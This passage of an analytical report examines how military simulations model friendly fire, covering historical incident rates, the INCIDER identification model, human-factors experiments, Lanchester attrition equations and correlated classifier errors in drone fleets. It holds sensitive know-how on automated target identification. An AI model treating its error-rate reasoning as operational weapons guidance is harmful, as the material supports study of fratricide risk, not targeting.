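| Falklands, 1982 | 0.08 | 20 | 242 |
| Kuwait, 1991 | 0.23 | 20 | 87 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 0.07 | 46 | 637 |

Syms calls these rates broadly similar and notes that a sample from Normandy in 1944 gave a rate of about 0.1. He concludes that the rate depends more on human factors than on technology. The figures support him only in part, because the 1991 rate is three times the 2003 rate. If all three operations had shared one underlying rate (86 incidents in 966 unit-days), the 1991 campaign should have had about eight incidents. If incidents are independent, 20 or more would occur by chance in only about one in 6,000 such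 campaigns.

Syms attributes the difference to tempo, since the 1991 ground war was short and intense. That is plausible, but if so, days in the field are a poor measure of exposure, and a simulation should count encounters instead. Rates could also have stayed steady over 60 years because changes cancelled out. Syms notes that satellite navigation helped units stay where they should be, while thermal sights let gunners fire at "hot blobs" too far away to recognise.

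The catalogue has strong biases. The Second World War supplies 1,130 of the incidents, largely because the contributors read English-language histories. Waterloo forms a small peak because Captain Siborne researched that battle so thoroughly. Before the Second World War, writers mostly recorded the costliest incidents or those involving famous people. The 2000s were on course for the most incidents since the 1940s, but Syms thinks this reflects better reporting, because the Vietnam War involved more fighting than the wars of the 2000s.

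More important for a modeller, nobody recorded the times when soldiers saw a friendly vehicle and correctly held their fire. Modellers can therefore use the catalogue to calculate incidents per unit-day, but not the share of encounters in which soldiers fired on a friendly vehicle, which an agent-based model needs.

Deaths are easier to count than incidents, but the numbers can be very small. Between 21 March and 30 April 2003, friendly fire killed 6 of the 33 British personnel who died in the Iraq operation (18 per cent) and 19 of the 139 Americans (14 per cent). Leaving out accidents, natural causes and one unconfirmed case raises the shares to 43 and 17 per cent. Two of the six British friendly-fire deaths were the crew of the Tornado, so a single Patriot engagement accounts for a third of the British total, and the gap between the two countries is weak evidence of a difference in competence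 or equipment.

Syms reports that filtering 2,600 records by date, environment and circumstances can leave about 35, and he regards fewer than about 30 as perhaps too few for statistics. A search for highly automated weapons would presumably leave fewer still. He therefore wants analysts to use history and simulation together, since only simulation can explore equipment that has never been used in war. He also warns that an analyst with too little history cannot distinguish a trend from noise, whereas a modeller with too few data can fill the gap with an assumption and still get an answer that looks certain.

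### One observer and one unknown object

The catalogue helped Dstl to build a much smaller kind of simulation, the Integrative Combat Identification Entity Relationship model, or INCIDER. It represents one person who approaches one unknown object and has to decide what it is. In the 2006 version the object stands still and does nothing. Its true identity is friendly, hostile, neutral or "non-target", which covers wildlife and empty buildings. (In the first Gulf War, somebody mistook two buzzards on a water tower for sentries.)

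INCIDER has three groups of inputs. The physical inputs give the probability that each sensor, including the observer's own eyes, identifies the object at a given range. The operational inputs include the terrain, the starting distance and what the briefing led the observer to expect. The human inputs include both fixed traits, such as personality, training and experience, and changing conditions, such as stress and fatigue. An analyst can also specify whether the observer has been involved in an earlier fratricide.

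A run repeats a loop in which the observer first takes a glimpse through each sensor and checks any reports from other units. The program's fusion engine then combines these, multiplying the confidence from each source by a trust factor, which represents how far the observer trusts that source. For example, if a sight gives a confidence of 0.8 that the object is hostile and its trust factor is 0.5, the sight contributes 0.4.

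The decision engine then compares the combined evidence with what the observer already expected. People tend to favour evidence that confirms their expectations, so the program sets how much contrary evidence it takes to change the observer's mind. This amount increases with the strength of the observer's bias and also depends on stress and personality. The revised opinion becomes the expectation for the next glimpse. The observer also chooses a next action, such as moving closer, pausing or reporting to headquarters.

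The loop ends when the observer is certain enough, runs out of time, gets too close or reaches a set level of stress. In Dean and Handley's example, a commander told to expect the enemy first takes a distant object for an enemy. As he gets closer, he sees that it is a tank, possibly a British Challenger, and remembers that friendly units are nearby. Then an identification device reports "friendly", and by the time he is within the enemy's estimated firing range and must decide, he is convinced that the tank is on his side. If he had reached that range before the device replied, he might well have made the wrong decision.

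Two runs with the same settings can end differently, because a sensor has only a certain probability of identifying the object at a given distance. Analysts therefore repeat the encounter to estimate how often the observer is right and how long the decision takes. They then change one input, such as the quality of the briefing, and repeat the encounter again. The model covers only identification, not the decision to fire or its effect on the mission.

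### How far Dstl had tested the model

In June 2006, Dean and Handley described INCIDER's relationships as theoretical and neither validated nor calibrated, although they called the model "partially validated" in their slides from the same conference. The model could reproduce the kinds of misidentification that lead to fratricide and civilian deaths. Serving personnel told the team it was the best representation of the process they had seen. Their opinion is evidence that the model is plausible, but it does not show that the predicted error rates are right, because experts can recognise a realistic sequence of events without knowing how often it happens.

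The team planned a harder test, starting in July 2006. Volunteers with known personality profiles would make identifications in a stressful virtual environment, while the experimenters varied the briefing and the complexity of the scene. The team would then compare the volunteers' decisions with the model's and adjust the model's human inputs. Larger simulations or live exercises would follow. Until then, the team expected the model to be better at ranking remedies than at predicting how much each would achieve. A British equipment programme had already used a prototype to compare remedies, with settings based on military judgement. Such a ranking may be useful, but it depends on the opinions of whoever chose the settings.

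INCIDER also models only one observer. To study a battle, the team needed to give every simulated unit its own version of that observer. Spaans, Spoelstra and colleagues (2006), in *Team 8*, record this as the ultimate aim of a combat identification team at an international workshop that November. Such a model would let analysts compare remedies by their effect on both fratricide and combat effectiveness. Dean, Vincent and colleagues describe an approach to building one in *Representing a Combat ID Analysis Tool within an Agent Based Constructive Simulation*.

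According to Dean and Handley's slides, the simulation would have to keep the true position of every unit, a shared picture of the battle with late reports, misplaced symbols and missing units, and each observer's own beliefs, which start from the briefing and change during the mission. If each unit in a force of 100 may form a belief about the other 99, the simulation has up to 9,900 beliefs to update. Dean and Handley expected the work to be complex and to need immense computing power by the standards of 2006. Giving each unit a simpler observer could reduce that need, but might make the simulation less realistic. Computers are much faster now, but that doesn't fix the shortage of data on how people decide.

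### What experiments measured

Defence Research and Development Canada, the Canadian government's military research agency, supplied some of those data. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) asked 30 people to shoot enemy soldiers and spare friendly ones in a modified computer game, though the reported statistics correspond to 24 of them. Figures crossed the scene one at a time, in ten blocks of ten friends and ten enemies each. Players could tell the sides apart by uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether the figure paused. These cues were completely reliable in the first and last blocks. In each of the other eight, two figures on one side had a single cue that normally belonged to the other side, such as a friendly soldier with an enemy rifle.

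Players shot more than 80 per cent of the enemies in every block, but they shot at 15 to 25 per cent of the friends. The misleading cues changed the hit rate somewhat, but the differences in shots at friends were too small to distinguish from chance. A few months earlier, Bryant (2009) had summarised the same experiment in *Combat Identification (15au)* as showing that uncertain cues on friends increased shots at friends. The later report deserves more weight because it gives the statistical tests.

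The researchers analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say "enemy". The first, called sensitivity, is *d*′ = *z*(H) − *z*(F), where H is the share of enemies shot, F is the share of friends shot, and *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A player who shoots 90 per cent of enemies and 20 per cent of friends has a *d*′ of about 2.1. If that player becomes more cautious without getting better at telling the sides apart, cutting F to 5 per cent reduces H to about 68 per cent, and cutting F to 1 per cent reduces H to about 42 per cent. Stricter rules of engagement lower both H and F in this way, while a better sensor or clearer markings can raise H and lower F at the same time.

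Battle models should not use the 15 to 25 per cent as the error rate of real soldiers. The players were laboratory staff, students and other volunteers recruited from universities, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. Half of the figures were enemies, whereas in the Patriot case friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one. Bryant and Smith also needed many errors to detect differences between blocks. The experiment is better evidence of whether changing conditions affects people's decisions than of how often they would shoot a friend in war.

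In another experiment that Bryant summarises, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village after reading that there was, or was not, a general threat. The experiment tested a model in which each cue raises or lowers a person's readiness to call someone hostile until it crosses a threshold. Stronger cues helped the reservists identify enemies correctly. Expecting a threat did not significantly help, but it marginally increased the number of friendly or neutral people they called hostile. This supports INCIDER's assumption that a briefing can bias an identification, but the effect was too weak to set the size of the bias.

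Bryant's project also studied a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser query to a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. As with aircraft IFF, no reply means only that the target is unknown. Participants struggled to judge the device's reliability, and their trust in it affected how much they relied on it. When the researchers told them its true reliability, they relied on it more appropriately. A simulation in which every operator knows how reliable the equipment is will therefore probably underestimate misuse.

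The team hoped to repeat its work in the field but found no exercise that offered enough control. Forward air controllers make many of the key identification decisions, but at one exercise the team considered, in Florida in 2008, they were helping to run the event instead of taking part, so they would have produced no data.

### When the identifier is a machine

A machine identifies targets in much the same way as the observer in INCIDER. It gathers evidence, combines it with prior expectations, and stops when it reaches a threshold or runs out of time. The model's structure therefore carries over fairly well, but most of the parameters set for humans need replacing.

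A model of the decision can represent expectation as a prior probability, the chance that an object is hostile before the sensors examine it, and caution as the probability required for firing. Suppose commanders consider hitting a friend 19 times as bad as letting an enemy go. The machine should then fire only when the probability that the target is an enemy exceeds 19/20, or 95 per cent. Suppose also that an enemy vehicle is 20 times as likely as a friendly one to produce the image its camera records. If three-quarters of the vehicles in the area are enemies, the odds that the target is an enemy start at 3 to 1 and rise to 60 to 1, or about 98 per cent, so the machine fires. If nine in ten are friendly, the odds rise only to 20 to 9, or about 69 per cent, so it does not fire.

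The camera, the image and the software are identical in both cases. Testers therefore need to know which prior the machine will use in war, who can change it, and what happens when it is out of date. The prior may also be hard to find, because a classifier trained on equal numbers of friendly and enemy vehicles can have even odds built in without any engineer having chosen them.

Fatigue, fear and personality don't affect a machine, but it can still develop something like the human bias towards confirming a first impression. INCIDER feeds each opinion into the next glimpse, and software may do the same with successive camera frames. If each frame favours "enemy" by 2 to 1 and the software treats ten frames as independent, the combined evidence grows to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. But ten nearly identical pictures of the same camouflage net contain little more information than one, so the software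 becomes almost certain when the evidence still favours "enemy" by little more than 2 to 1. A simulation that draws a new random error for every frame would hide this fault, because the errors would average out.

A single probability can also hide how little evidence supports it. A 50 per cent chance of "enemy" might mean that two good sensors gave conflicting readings, or that neither detected anything useful. In *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, Farrell (2022) argues that an automated identifier must account for uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance and convey them to its user. Such theories of evidence let the software leave some of its belief uncommitted. After a missing IFF reply, for instance, much of the belief could stay with "unknown" instead of moving to "hostile". Where a person still approves each shot, the Canadian findings on trust apply to that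 person, so the model again has to include fatigue and bias at that step.

Replacing the human observer with a machine also leaves command errors in place. A machine given the wrong unit boundary or an old list of friendly positions has the same problem as a badly briefed soldier. Dean and Handley add that people may respond to better identification by taking more risks, as drivers may in safer cars. With drones, the commander rather than the drone may take more risks, by sending a drone with a better classifier into places where more friendly troops are nearby.

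The largest change comes when there are many identifiers. Soldiers who hear the same bad briefing can all make the same mistake, but they differ in experience and temperament, so one of them may hesitate. Copies of one classifier lack these differences, which leaves them open to common-cause error. If analysts give every drone in a swarm its own INCIDER-style observer with independent random errors, the simulated drones' errors will vary more than the real drones' would. Analysts should instead draw the classifier's error once for each kind of object and set of conditions, then apply it to every drone running that version of the software.

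## What averaged combat models leave out, and how much detail is enough

A simulation that gives every drone its own sensors, beliefs and errors needs a lot of data and computing. Many military simulations avoid this by computing losses from averages, often with some form of the equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. An Australian defence report, *Fractal Effects in Lanchester Models of Combat* (2009), describes Lanchester's equations as among the most misunderstood and misused models of combat, though still the mechanism behind many simulation systems. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) still treats them as combat's equivalent of Newton's second law.

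### Lanchester's equations

Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, gives the standard version for two forces, Blue and Red, that aim their fire at each other:

dB/dt = −ρR

dR/dt = −βB

Here B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting at time t, and dB/dt and dR/dt are the rates at which those numbers change. Each Red unit destroys ρ Blue units per unit of time, and each Blue unit destroys β Red units. If 100 Red tanks each destroy 0.02 Blue tanks an hour, Blue loses 2 tanks an hour. ρ and β stay fixed throughout the battle, and all units on a side are alike.

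Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives β(B₀² − B²) = ρ(R₀² − R²), where B₀ and R₀ are the starting numbers. Blue therefore wins if βB₀² is greater than ρR₀². Because the numbers are squared and the effectiveness is not, a force with twice as many units beats one whose units are three times as effective. MacKay (2005) uses this example in *Lanchester combat models* to show how much a simple model can teach.

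The equations leave no room for mistaken identity. Kress points out that they assume perfect visibility of targets on both sides. A version for wars with many sides, which Kress, Lin and MacKay, in *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War*, set out, subtracts the losses that each force suffers from every other force but none that it inflicts on itself. An analyst who wants friendly fire has to add it. MacKay mentions that an extra loss in proportion to a force's own size will do, which changes Blue's equation to:

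dB/dt = −ρR − φB

The new symbol φ is the fraction of Blue's units that Blue's own fire destroys per unit of time. The two sides destroy each other completely if R stays at a fixed multiple c of B as both shrink to zero. Substituting R = cB into the two equations gives ρc² + φc = β. When the sides are equally effective, c is 1 without friendly fire, so equal forces fight to a draw. Any friendly fire lowers c below 1, so Blue then needs more units than Red to draw.

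The number of extra units Blue needs depends on φ, which the analyst sets. In *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, Colonel Kenneth Steinweg writes that friendly fire was generally thought to cause less than 2 per cent of a force's casualties, but that he found 10 to 15 per cent when he reviewed medical studies and official medical reports from twentieth-century wars. If the analyst sets φ so that friendly fire causes 2 per cent of Blue's losses when the forces are equal, Blue needs about 1 per cent more units than Red for a draw. Changing only φ, so that friendly fire causes 15 per cent of those losses, raises the requirement to about 9 per cent more.

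The form of the friendly-fire term is also a choice. Once Blue has destroyed the last Red unit, the equation becomes dB/dt = −φB, and Blue's units keep destroying one another unless the analyst adds a rule to stop them. An analyst could also argue that friendly fire depends on how many pairs of friendly units can meet, and use φB² instead. Doubling the force would then quadruple its rate of friendly-fire losses instead of doubling it. The equations give no reason to prefer either version, and they don't distinguish friendly fire caused by a broken transponder from friendly fire caused by a wrong map. An analyst can represent better identification equipment by halving φ, but that assumes the reduction in friendly fire that the study was supposed to find.

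Kress reviews one extension that comes closer to mistaken identity, in which a state's forces fight R insurgents hiding in a population of P. The quality of the state's target information is μ, a number between 0 and 1, and the share of its fire that hits civilians by mistake is (1 − μ)(1 − R/P). If insurgents make up 1 per cent of the population and μ is 0.9, that share is 0.1 × 0.99, or 9.9 per cent. An analyst could adapt the formula to friendly units, and the errors would then rise with the proportion of friends in the area, as they should. But μ is another input, so the analyst must look outside the model to learn why target information is poor or what would improve it.

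### A hundred drones and one convoy

Even a correct φ can leave out the greatest danger. For example, a force might send 100 drones over a road that a friendly convoy is using, and each drone might have a 1 per cent chance of misidentifying the convoy as hostile. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly *k* drones make the mistake is C(100, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* drones from 100. Adding the terms for *k* = 10 to 100 gives the chance of ten or more errors, about 7.6 in 100 million.

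If all the drones run the same classifier, and the light on the convoy causes it to fail in 1 per cent of operations, then every drone makes the mistake in those operations and none does in the rest.

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | about 1 | about 10 |
| Chance of no errors | 37 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Chance of ten or more errors | below 1 in 10 million | 1 per cent |

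Ten or more errors are about 130,000 times as likely in the fleet with the shared fault as in the fleet without it. A model that uses only the expected number of errors gives the same answer for both fleets, because that number is one for both.

Counting vehicles makes the average even more misleading. Suppose the convoy has ten vehicles and each mistaken drone destroys one until none are left. The fleet with independent errors destroys about one vehicle per operation on average. The fleet with the shared fault averages only 0.1, because when the fault occurs, 90 of its 100 mistaken drones have nothing left to hit. An analyst who ranked the two by average losses would choose the fleet with the shared fault, despite its 1 per cent chance of destroying the whole convoy. That fleet would probably look better in testing too, since there is a 61 per cent chance that 50 simulated operations would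 produce no errors.

Real fleets will usually fall between these extremes. Even if only a tenth of each drone's 1 per cent risk comes from the shared fault, the chance of ten or more errors is about 0.1 per cent, or about 13,000 times as high as with full independence.

The analyst can correct this without a finer model by keeping the averages and adding one random draw per operation that decides whether the shared fault is present. *A Robust Decision Making Framework for Optimal Strategy Selection in Warfare* (2022) takes a similar approach with a random version of Lanchester's equations, simulating battles with independent success probabilities and then with strongly dependent ones. To find out how strong the dependence is, somebody must run the drones' real classifier on the same scenes or examine which parts the drones share.

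### Geometry, timing and feedback

Lanchester's equations leave out the positions of units. *Describing Rates of Interaction between Multiple Autonomous Entities* objects that they treat units as identical and evenly spread, which makes them "virtually useless in many modern scenarios", where forces are scattered and often clustered. Friendly fire depends heavily on such clustering. Two airspace plans can have the same numbers of sorties and missile batteries, but one may keep returning aircraft clear of the batteries while the other sends half of them directly over one. The RAF Tornado was lost on a route of the second kind, and a model that uses only the average density of aircraft would treat the two plans as equal.

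Averages over time cause a similar error. Suppose friendly jets are returning to a ship for 5 per cent of the day and enemy missiles are approaching it for 5 per cent. If the two are unrelated, they overlap for 0.25 per cent of the day. But an enemy who fires back as soon as a raid ends will send missiles in while the jets are coming home, so the overlap could be as much as 5 per cent, 20 times as long. The *Gettysburg* faced a combination of this kind.

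Delays matter because automated systems act at deadlines. The air-defence battery in the earlier example waited 20 seconds for the command software to report an aircraft as friendly. If nine answers in ten take 5 seconds and the tenth takes 35, the average is 8 seconds. A model that uses the average would never miss the deadline, but the real battery would miss it one time in ten. Timing detail can also be lost when engineers link two simulations. Davis and Zeigler, in *Multi-resolution Modeling and Integrated Families of Models*, describe a model that updates each vehicle about once a second, linked to another that updates about once a minute, and ask how the slower one can handle short-lived combat. The battery's whole decision would fit between two of the slower model's updates.

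A moving object changes position while a message about it is on its way. *Informing and Calibrating a Multiresolution Exploratory Analysis Model with High Resolution Simulation* (Davis, Bigelow and McEver, 2000) measured the effect in simulations of long-range missile attacks on an invading army. An army officer chose where and when each missile should land, using information that would be 11 to 20 minutes old at impact. The enemy's armoured vehicles drove at 76 kilometres an hour, so they covered 14 to 25 kilometres in that time. In the three cases studied, 94 to 100 per cent of the shots arrived while some part of the column was in the target area, but only 56 to 71 per cent arrived during the period when armoured vehicles were passing through.

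Every vehicle in the column was hostile, so these errors only wasted missiles. If friendly vehicles had been using the same roads, some of the late shots might have hit them. A simulation would reveal this risk only if it moved the vehicles while the missile was in flight and tracked their true and reported positions separately, as some simulations already do. *Adapting Modeling & Simulation for Network Enabled Operations* (Moffat, 2011) shows one scene from a British wargame in three versions: the true situation, Blue's perception of it and Red's.

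In Lanchester's equations, each side affects the other only by destroying its units. Automated systems can also react to a launch, a radar signal or an approach. Let *g* be the average number of new shots that each shot provokes, counting both sides. One accidental shot then leads to an average total of 1 + *g* + *g*² + … shots, or 1/(1 − *g*) if *g* is less than 1. That is two shots when *g* is 0.5 and ten when *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the exchange may continue until one side runs out of weapons.

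Averaging *g* across different conditions hides that threshold. If *g* is 0.5 in half of all encounters and 1.1 in the other half, the mean of 0.8 suggests a contained exchange of five shots, although half of the encounters have no such limit. More detail will not necessarily help, because Davis and Bigelow (1998), in *Experiments in Multiresolution Modeling (MRM)*, observe that most detailed military models are "scripted" and omit adaptive behaviour. A simulation can show the terrain in fine detail and still have each drone follow a fixed path whatever happens around it.

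### Calibrating coarse models with detailed ones

Paul Davis and his colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, have worked since the early 1990s on using coarse and detailed models together. Davis and Bigelow define multi-resolution modelling as building one model, or a family of models, to describe the same phenomena at different levels of resolution. Davis and Zeigler list four levels in military use. Engineering models represent parts of a single weapon over fractions of a second, and engagement models represent a few individual units over seconds or minutes. Mission models cover minutes to hours, and campaign models cover days to weeks with highly averaged forces. Modellers can use results from each level in the level above it.

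Suppose a detailed model tracks each of 100 drones and a coarse one tracks only how many survive. An analyst can run the detailed model for an hour of simulated time and then count the survivors, or count the drones first and run the coarse model for the same simulated hour. If both methods give the same number, the models are consistent for that purpose. Because the detailed model includes chance, the analyst should use its average over many runs for the comparison. Davis and Bigelow add that the final states need not match in every respect, as long as the models agree on what the analyst wants to know, such as which of several options is best.

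The missile study shows how the method works and why it can be laborious. Each missile destroyed about three enemy vehicles in simulations for a 1996 study, but only a fifth to a tenth as many in simulations for a 1998 study. The detailed simulation could represent about 1,500 systems on each side, but it had so many variables that the researchers could not easily tell why the results differed. The second scenario had more trees, more trucks and wider gaps between vehicles, but there was a plausible argument against each explanation. For example, the officer aimed only at clearings, so trees should have reduced the number of shots without reducing the effect of each one.

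Davis, Bigelow and McEver therefore built a small model that ran on a personal computer. In the model, a column of vehicles crosses a clearing, and a missile arrives early or late by a random amount that grows with the age of the target information. The missile destroys some fraction of the armoured vehicles that are in the open and within its reach when it arrives. They set the model's inputs using hundreds of shots simulated in detail. With up to about eight armoured vehicles in reach, a salvo of two missiles destroyed roughly 40 per cent of them. With more vehicles in reach, the number destroyed levelled off because each salvo carried a limited number of submunitions.

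The small model explained the puzzle. A missile that arrived several minutes late still found plenty of targets in a dense column, but against a sparse one it had to arrive at just the right time. Once calibrated, the small model credibly predicted changes in effectiveness of up to a hundredfold, and the researchers could use it to explore far more circumstances than the detailed simulation allowed. But the detailed runs revealed effects that the small model could not have produced. For example, when two lines of vehicles crossed, they confused the search software assumed for the submunitions, and most of the submunitions fell harmlessly between the lines.

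A friendly-fire study could work the same way. Analysts would run a detailed simulation of the batteries, drones and jamming many times, and count the wrongful shots for each combination of jamming, air traffic and alert level. The campaign model would then use the value of φ from those runs that matches the current conditions, instead of one constant. Using detailed simulations to set the values in coarse equations is an established practice. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) cites earlier work that estimated Lanchester's ordinary attrition rates from high-resolution simulations.

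This works only if the detailed model includes the mechanism. Otherwise, the campaign model will use a φ that is too low, and describing the model as "calibrated" will be falsely reassuring.

A simplified rule also works only within the range of conditions that the detailed runs covered. Davis and Zeigler compare this to liquid flow, where a simple description may hold while the flow is smooth but fail once it becomes turbulent. Heavy jamming could make a simplified rule for identification fail in a similar way, because messages that had only been slow would start to miss their deadlines. In *Broad and Selectively Deep*, Davis (2023) proposes tools that would warn analysts when they use a simplified rule outside its range.

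Detailed simulations must give the coarse model more than an average. Davis and Bigelow say that valid coarse models often need probability distributions, and sometimes correlations between variables that look independent. In the convoy example, a detailed study that reported only "one error per operation" would have left out the most important information.

Terms can also change meaning between levels. In the small missile model, a clearing was a gap of a certain width. In the detailed simulation, an officer looking at a wide picture from far away mistook short stretches of road broken up by trees and villages for clearings, and missed open corridors that a missile overhead could have used. A friendly-fire study could have the same problem with the word "engagement". If the detailed model counts each missile as an engagement and the campaign model counts each salvo, φ could be wrong by a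 factor of two or more.

Designing the models together from the start avoids some of these problems. Davis (1993) warns in *An Introduction to Variable-Resolution Modeling and Cross-Resolution Model Connection* that joining existing models without redesigning them is likely to cause trouble, because the combined model may run but produce results that are hard to understand. The missile study used an existing simulation with gaps in its records. The officer had not noted which group of vehicles he was aiming at, so the researchers could estimate his timing errors only indirectly. Without that information, friendly-fire analysts could not distinguish a friendly vehicle that somebody misidentified from one that happened to be near the intended target.

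### How much detail each mechanism needs

"High resolution" is too vague a specification for a friendly-fire study. Davis and Zeigler note that a model can represent individual vehicles but move them all in lockstep, calculate losses for the whole battalion and then divide those losses among the vehicles. Such a model would look detailed on a screen but would not simulate individual encounters. A better specification names the friendly-fire mechanism being studied and the parts of the model that produce it. The entries below are inferences from the accidents and examples above, not measured thresholds.

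| Failure mechanism | Least detail that can reveal it | What can stay coarse |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous combination of settings, such as launchers at ready in automatic mode | A list of the settings and of what each order changes | Almost everything else, including the map |
| A return route that crosses a friendly battery's field of fire | Actual routes, battery positions and classification rules, plus transponders that fail without the crew knowing | Aircraft handling and radar physics |
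| Stale tracks | Real message timing, including delays under jamming, with true and reported positions stored separately | The appearance of vehicles and terrain |
| Units with conflicting pictures of the battle | A separate picture for each unit, and data links that fail | The flight of each missile |
| A friendly radar mistaken for an enemy one | Radar emissions, the aircraft's warning receiver and what the pilot knows about friendly positions | Ground combat |
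| Mutual provocation | Each system's actual rules for responding, with every unit free to react | Damage to individual parts |
| A fault in a shared classifier | The actual fielded software, running on realistic sensor data with errors that persist from frame to frame | The wider campaign |
| False tracks caused by interference | Radar signals and the software that turns them into tracks | Logistics and troop movements |
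| Operators who trust a wrong label | Real crews at realistic consoles, under time pressure | Anything the crew cannot see or hear |

Different kinds of failure need different kinds of detail. Simulating a stale track requires precise timing but only rough physics, while simulating a classifier fault requires realistic images but perhaps only one vehicle and one drone. A single simulation with the maximum detail in every column would be very expensive, and real crews would still have to be added. The table covers only known failure mechanisms. An unexpected one is more likely to appear in a simulation that runs the real software of several systems together, because that code can contain faults nobody has thought of.

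*Fidelity and Validity* (Hughes and Rolek, 2003) offers a procedure for deciding which parts of a simulation need detail. For a simulated surface-to-air missile crew, Hughes and Rolek drew up a grid of the crew's tasks, such as tracking, launching and guiding a missile, against human processes, such as perception and decision-making. Analysts and experienced operators would rate how much each combination matters to the question under study, and spend money on modelling those rated high. Tracking skill rated high because jamming often forces crews to track by hand, and with this type of missile any tracking error becomes a guidance error. Decision-making during the missile's flight also rated high, since some flights last less than 20 seconds.

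The grid has to change with the study. Hughes and Rolek's illustration concerns whether the crew hits its target, so for a friendly-fire study the ratings would have to shift towards how the crew identifies the target. They also found that the reference descriptions modellers rely on concentrated on the physics of weapons and contained very little about operators. Modellers who add whatever detail is easiest to obtain will therefore tend to refine the radar model and neglect the people who interpret the radar.

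### The case for coarse models

Many experienced modellers would resist a general demand for more detail. Davis and Bigelow, who built both detailed and averaged models, write that the common impression that truth resides in detailed models is "simply wrong". Detailed models need enormous amounts of data, which are often unavailable or unreliable. Some knowledge also exists only at a higher level. For example, a commander may know from doctrine how a battle group will arrange itself on arrival, but not where each ship will be before then. Davis and Zeigler conclude that building one good high-resolution model is not the solution, even with fast computers, because people do not know enough to fill it in correctly.

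The most practical argument for coarse models is speed. Take ten uncertain inputs, such as the strength of the jamming and the density of air traffic, and give each a low, middle and high value. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and repeating each 100 times takes about 5.9 million runs. If a detailed run takes ten minutes, the full set takes 112 years on one processor, or about six weeks on a thousand. A coarse model that takes a thousandth of a second per run finishes the set in under two hours on one processor. In *A Unit-level Combat Resolution Algorithm Based on Entity-level Data*, Petty and Panagos (2008) say that models of whole units cover large areas and forces, often much faster than real time, but criticize them for ignoring the detailed performance data available.

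A detailed model can also give a precise but wrong answer. If testers show a drone's classifier a million computer-generated images and it makes 4,000 errors, the measured error rate is 0.4 per cent, with a sampling uncertainty of about 0.01 percentage points either way. But if the images contain no mud or smoke, the rate in the field could be 2 per cent, and another million images of the same kind would only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong number. A coarse model in which the analyst varies the rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent gives a less precise result that is more likely to include the truth.

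Detailed models are also hard to check against real wars. *Validation of the mission-based approach to representing command and control* (2004), a British study, compared simulations with real conflicts and reported that the simulated forces behaved in a valid and representative way. That supports using the model to study command in general, but it is little evidence that the model represents friendly fire correctly. If friendly fire causes 10 per cent of a force's losses, a model that doubles it by mistake will raise total losses by only 10 per cent, and the total could still match history reasonably well. Comparisons with field trials have other problems.

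Coarse models are also hard to validate. MacKay reports that Lanchester's equations fit the battle of Kursk poorly, and that researchers who varied the exponents to improve the fit found very different values for different battles. He concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle, but still values them because they make people think carefully about the conditions of a fight. If the equations poorly describe the losses they were designed to describe, there is even less reason to trust a friendly-fire rate that an analyst has added to them.

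The case for coarse models is strong when analysts want to estimate the losses from a known kind of friendly fire or find which conditions make it worse, but much weaker when nobody yet knows how the systems will fail. Running a coarse model under many conditions can show analysts where to look more closely, but only if the model includes some link between those conditions and the mistake. If φ is constant, an analyst could vary the jamming in every run and never see it cause friendly fire.

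A model can keep that link without much detail. For the battery in the earlier example, a useful model needs only the spread of message delays, the 20-second deadline and the chance that a friendly drone strays from its corridor. It could run millions of times in a few minutes, and it would show the danger rising sharply once delays approached the deadline. This would not work for a classifier, because its errors depend on how the software handles particular images, which nobody can reduce to a short rule. Testers would have to run the software itself, but they could do so on a few vehicles and pass the results to a coarser model.

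*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues for combining evidence in this way throughout a weapon's development. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers work separately, with different aims and levels of realism, and struggle to combine their results. The paper also finds that current testing often fails to adequately evaluate how a system interacts with other platforms and networks. For groups of autonomous systems, this gap would leave the coarse model without the numbers it needs most, such as how often two manufacturers' drones make the same mistake about the same vehicle.

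## Simulated battles between automated forces

In an agent-based simulation of a battle, a drone can shoot down another drone from its own side only if the programmer has made that possible. Two detailed studies of battles between drone swarms, both from the US Naval Postgraduate School in California, did not allow it. Their simulated drones always identified friend and enemy correctly, so neither study could have found a case of friendly fire, however many battles it ran. The studies still show how analysts design such experiments, and we can work out which of their conclusions might change if the drones could misidentify each other.

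### A ship and its interceptors

Munoz (2011), in *Agent-Based Simulation and Analysis of a Defensive UAV Swarm*, simulated a ship that launches small interceptor drones against 50 to 100 attacking drones. He modelled the attackers on the Israeli Harpy and Harop, which hunt for radars. Each attacker circles slowly until it detects the ship, then approaches at a fixed height and dives. The ship sends one, two or three interceptors against each attacker. An interceptor explodes when it comes close enough to its target and has a 0.85 probability of destroying it.

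Munoz varied eleven factors. Six described the defence: the interceptors' speed, endurance and blast range, the number sent against each attacker, the ship's detection range, and the number of hits it could take. The other five were the number of attackers, their dive angle and their speed in each of the three phases of flight. He ran 151 combinations of these factors 50 times each, for a total of 7,550 battles, and measured the share of attackers destroyed. He then ran another 2,150 battles that varied only the factors that seemed to matter most.

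Five factors were important: the interceptors' speed and endurance, the number sent against each attacker, the number of hits the ship could take, and the attackers' approach speed. In the last set of runs, every configuration that destroyed more than 90 per cent of the attackers sent three interceptors against each one. Most of those that destroyed fewer than half sent only one. If the interceptors all arrive and succeed or fail independently, an attacker survives one interceptor 15 per cent of the time, but survives three only 0.15³, or about 0.3 per cent, of the time.

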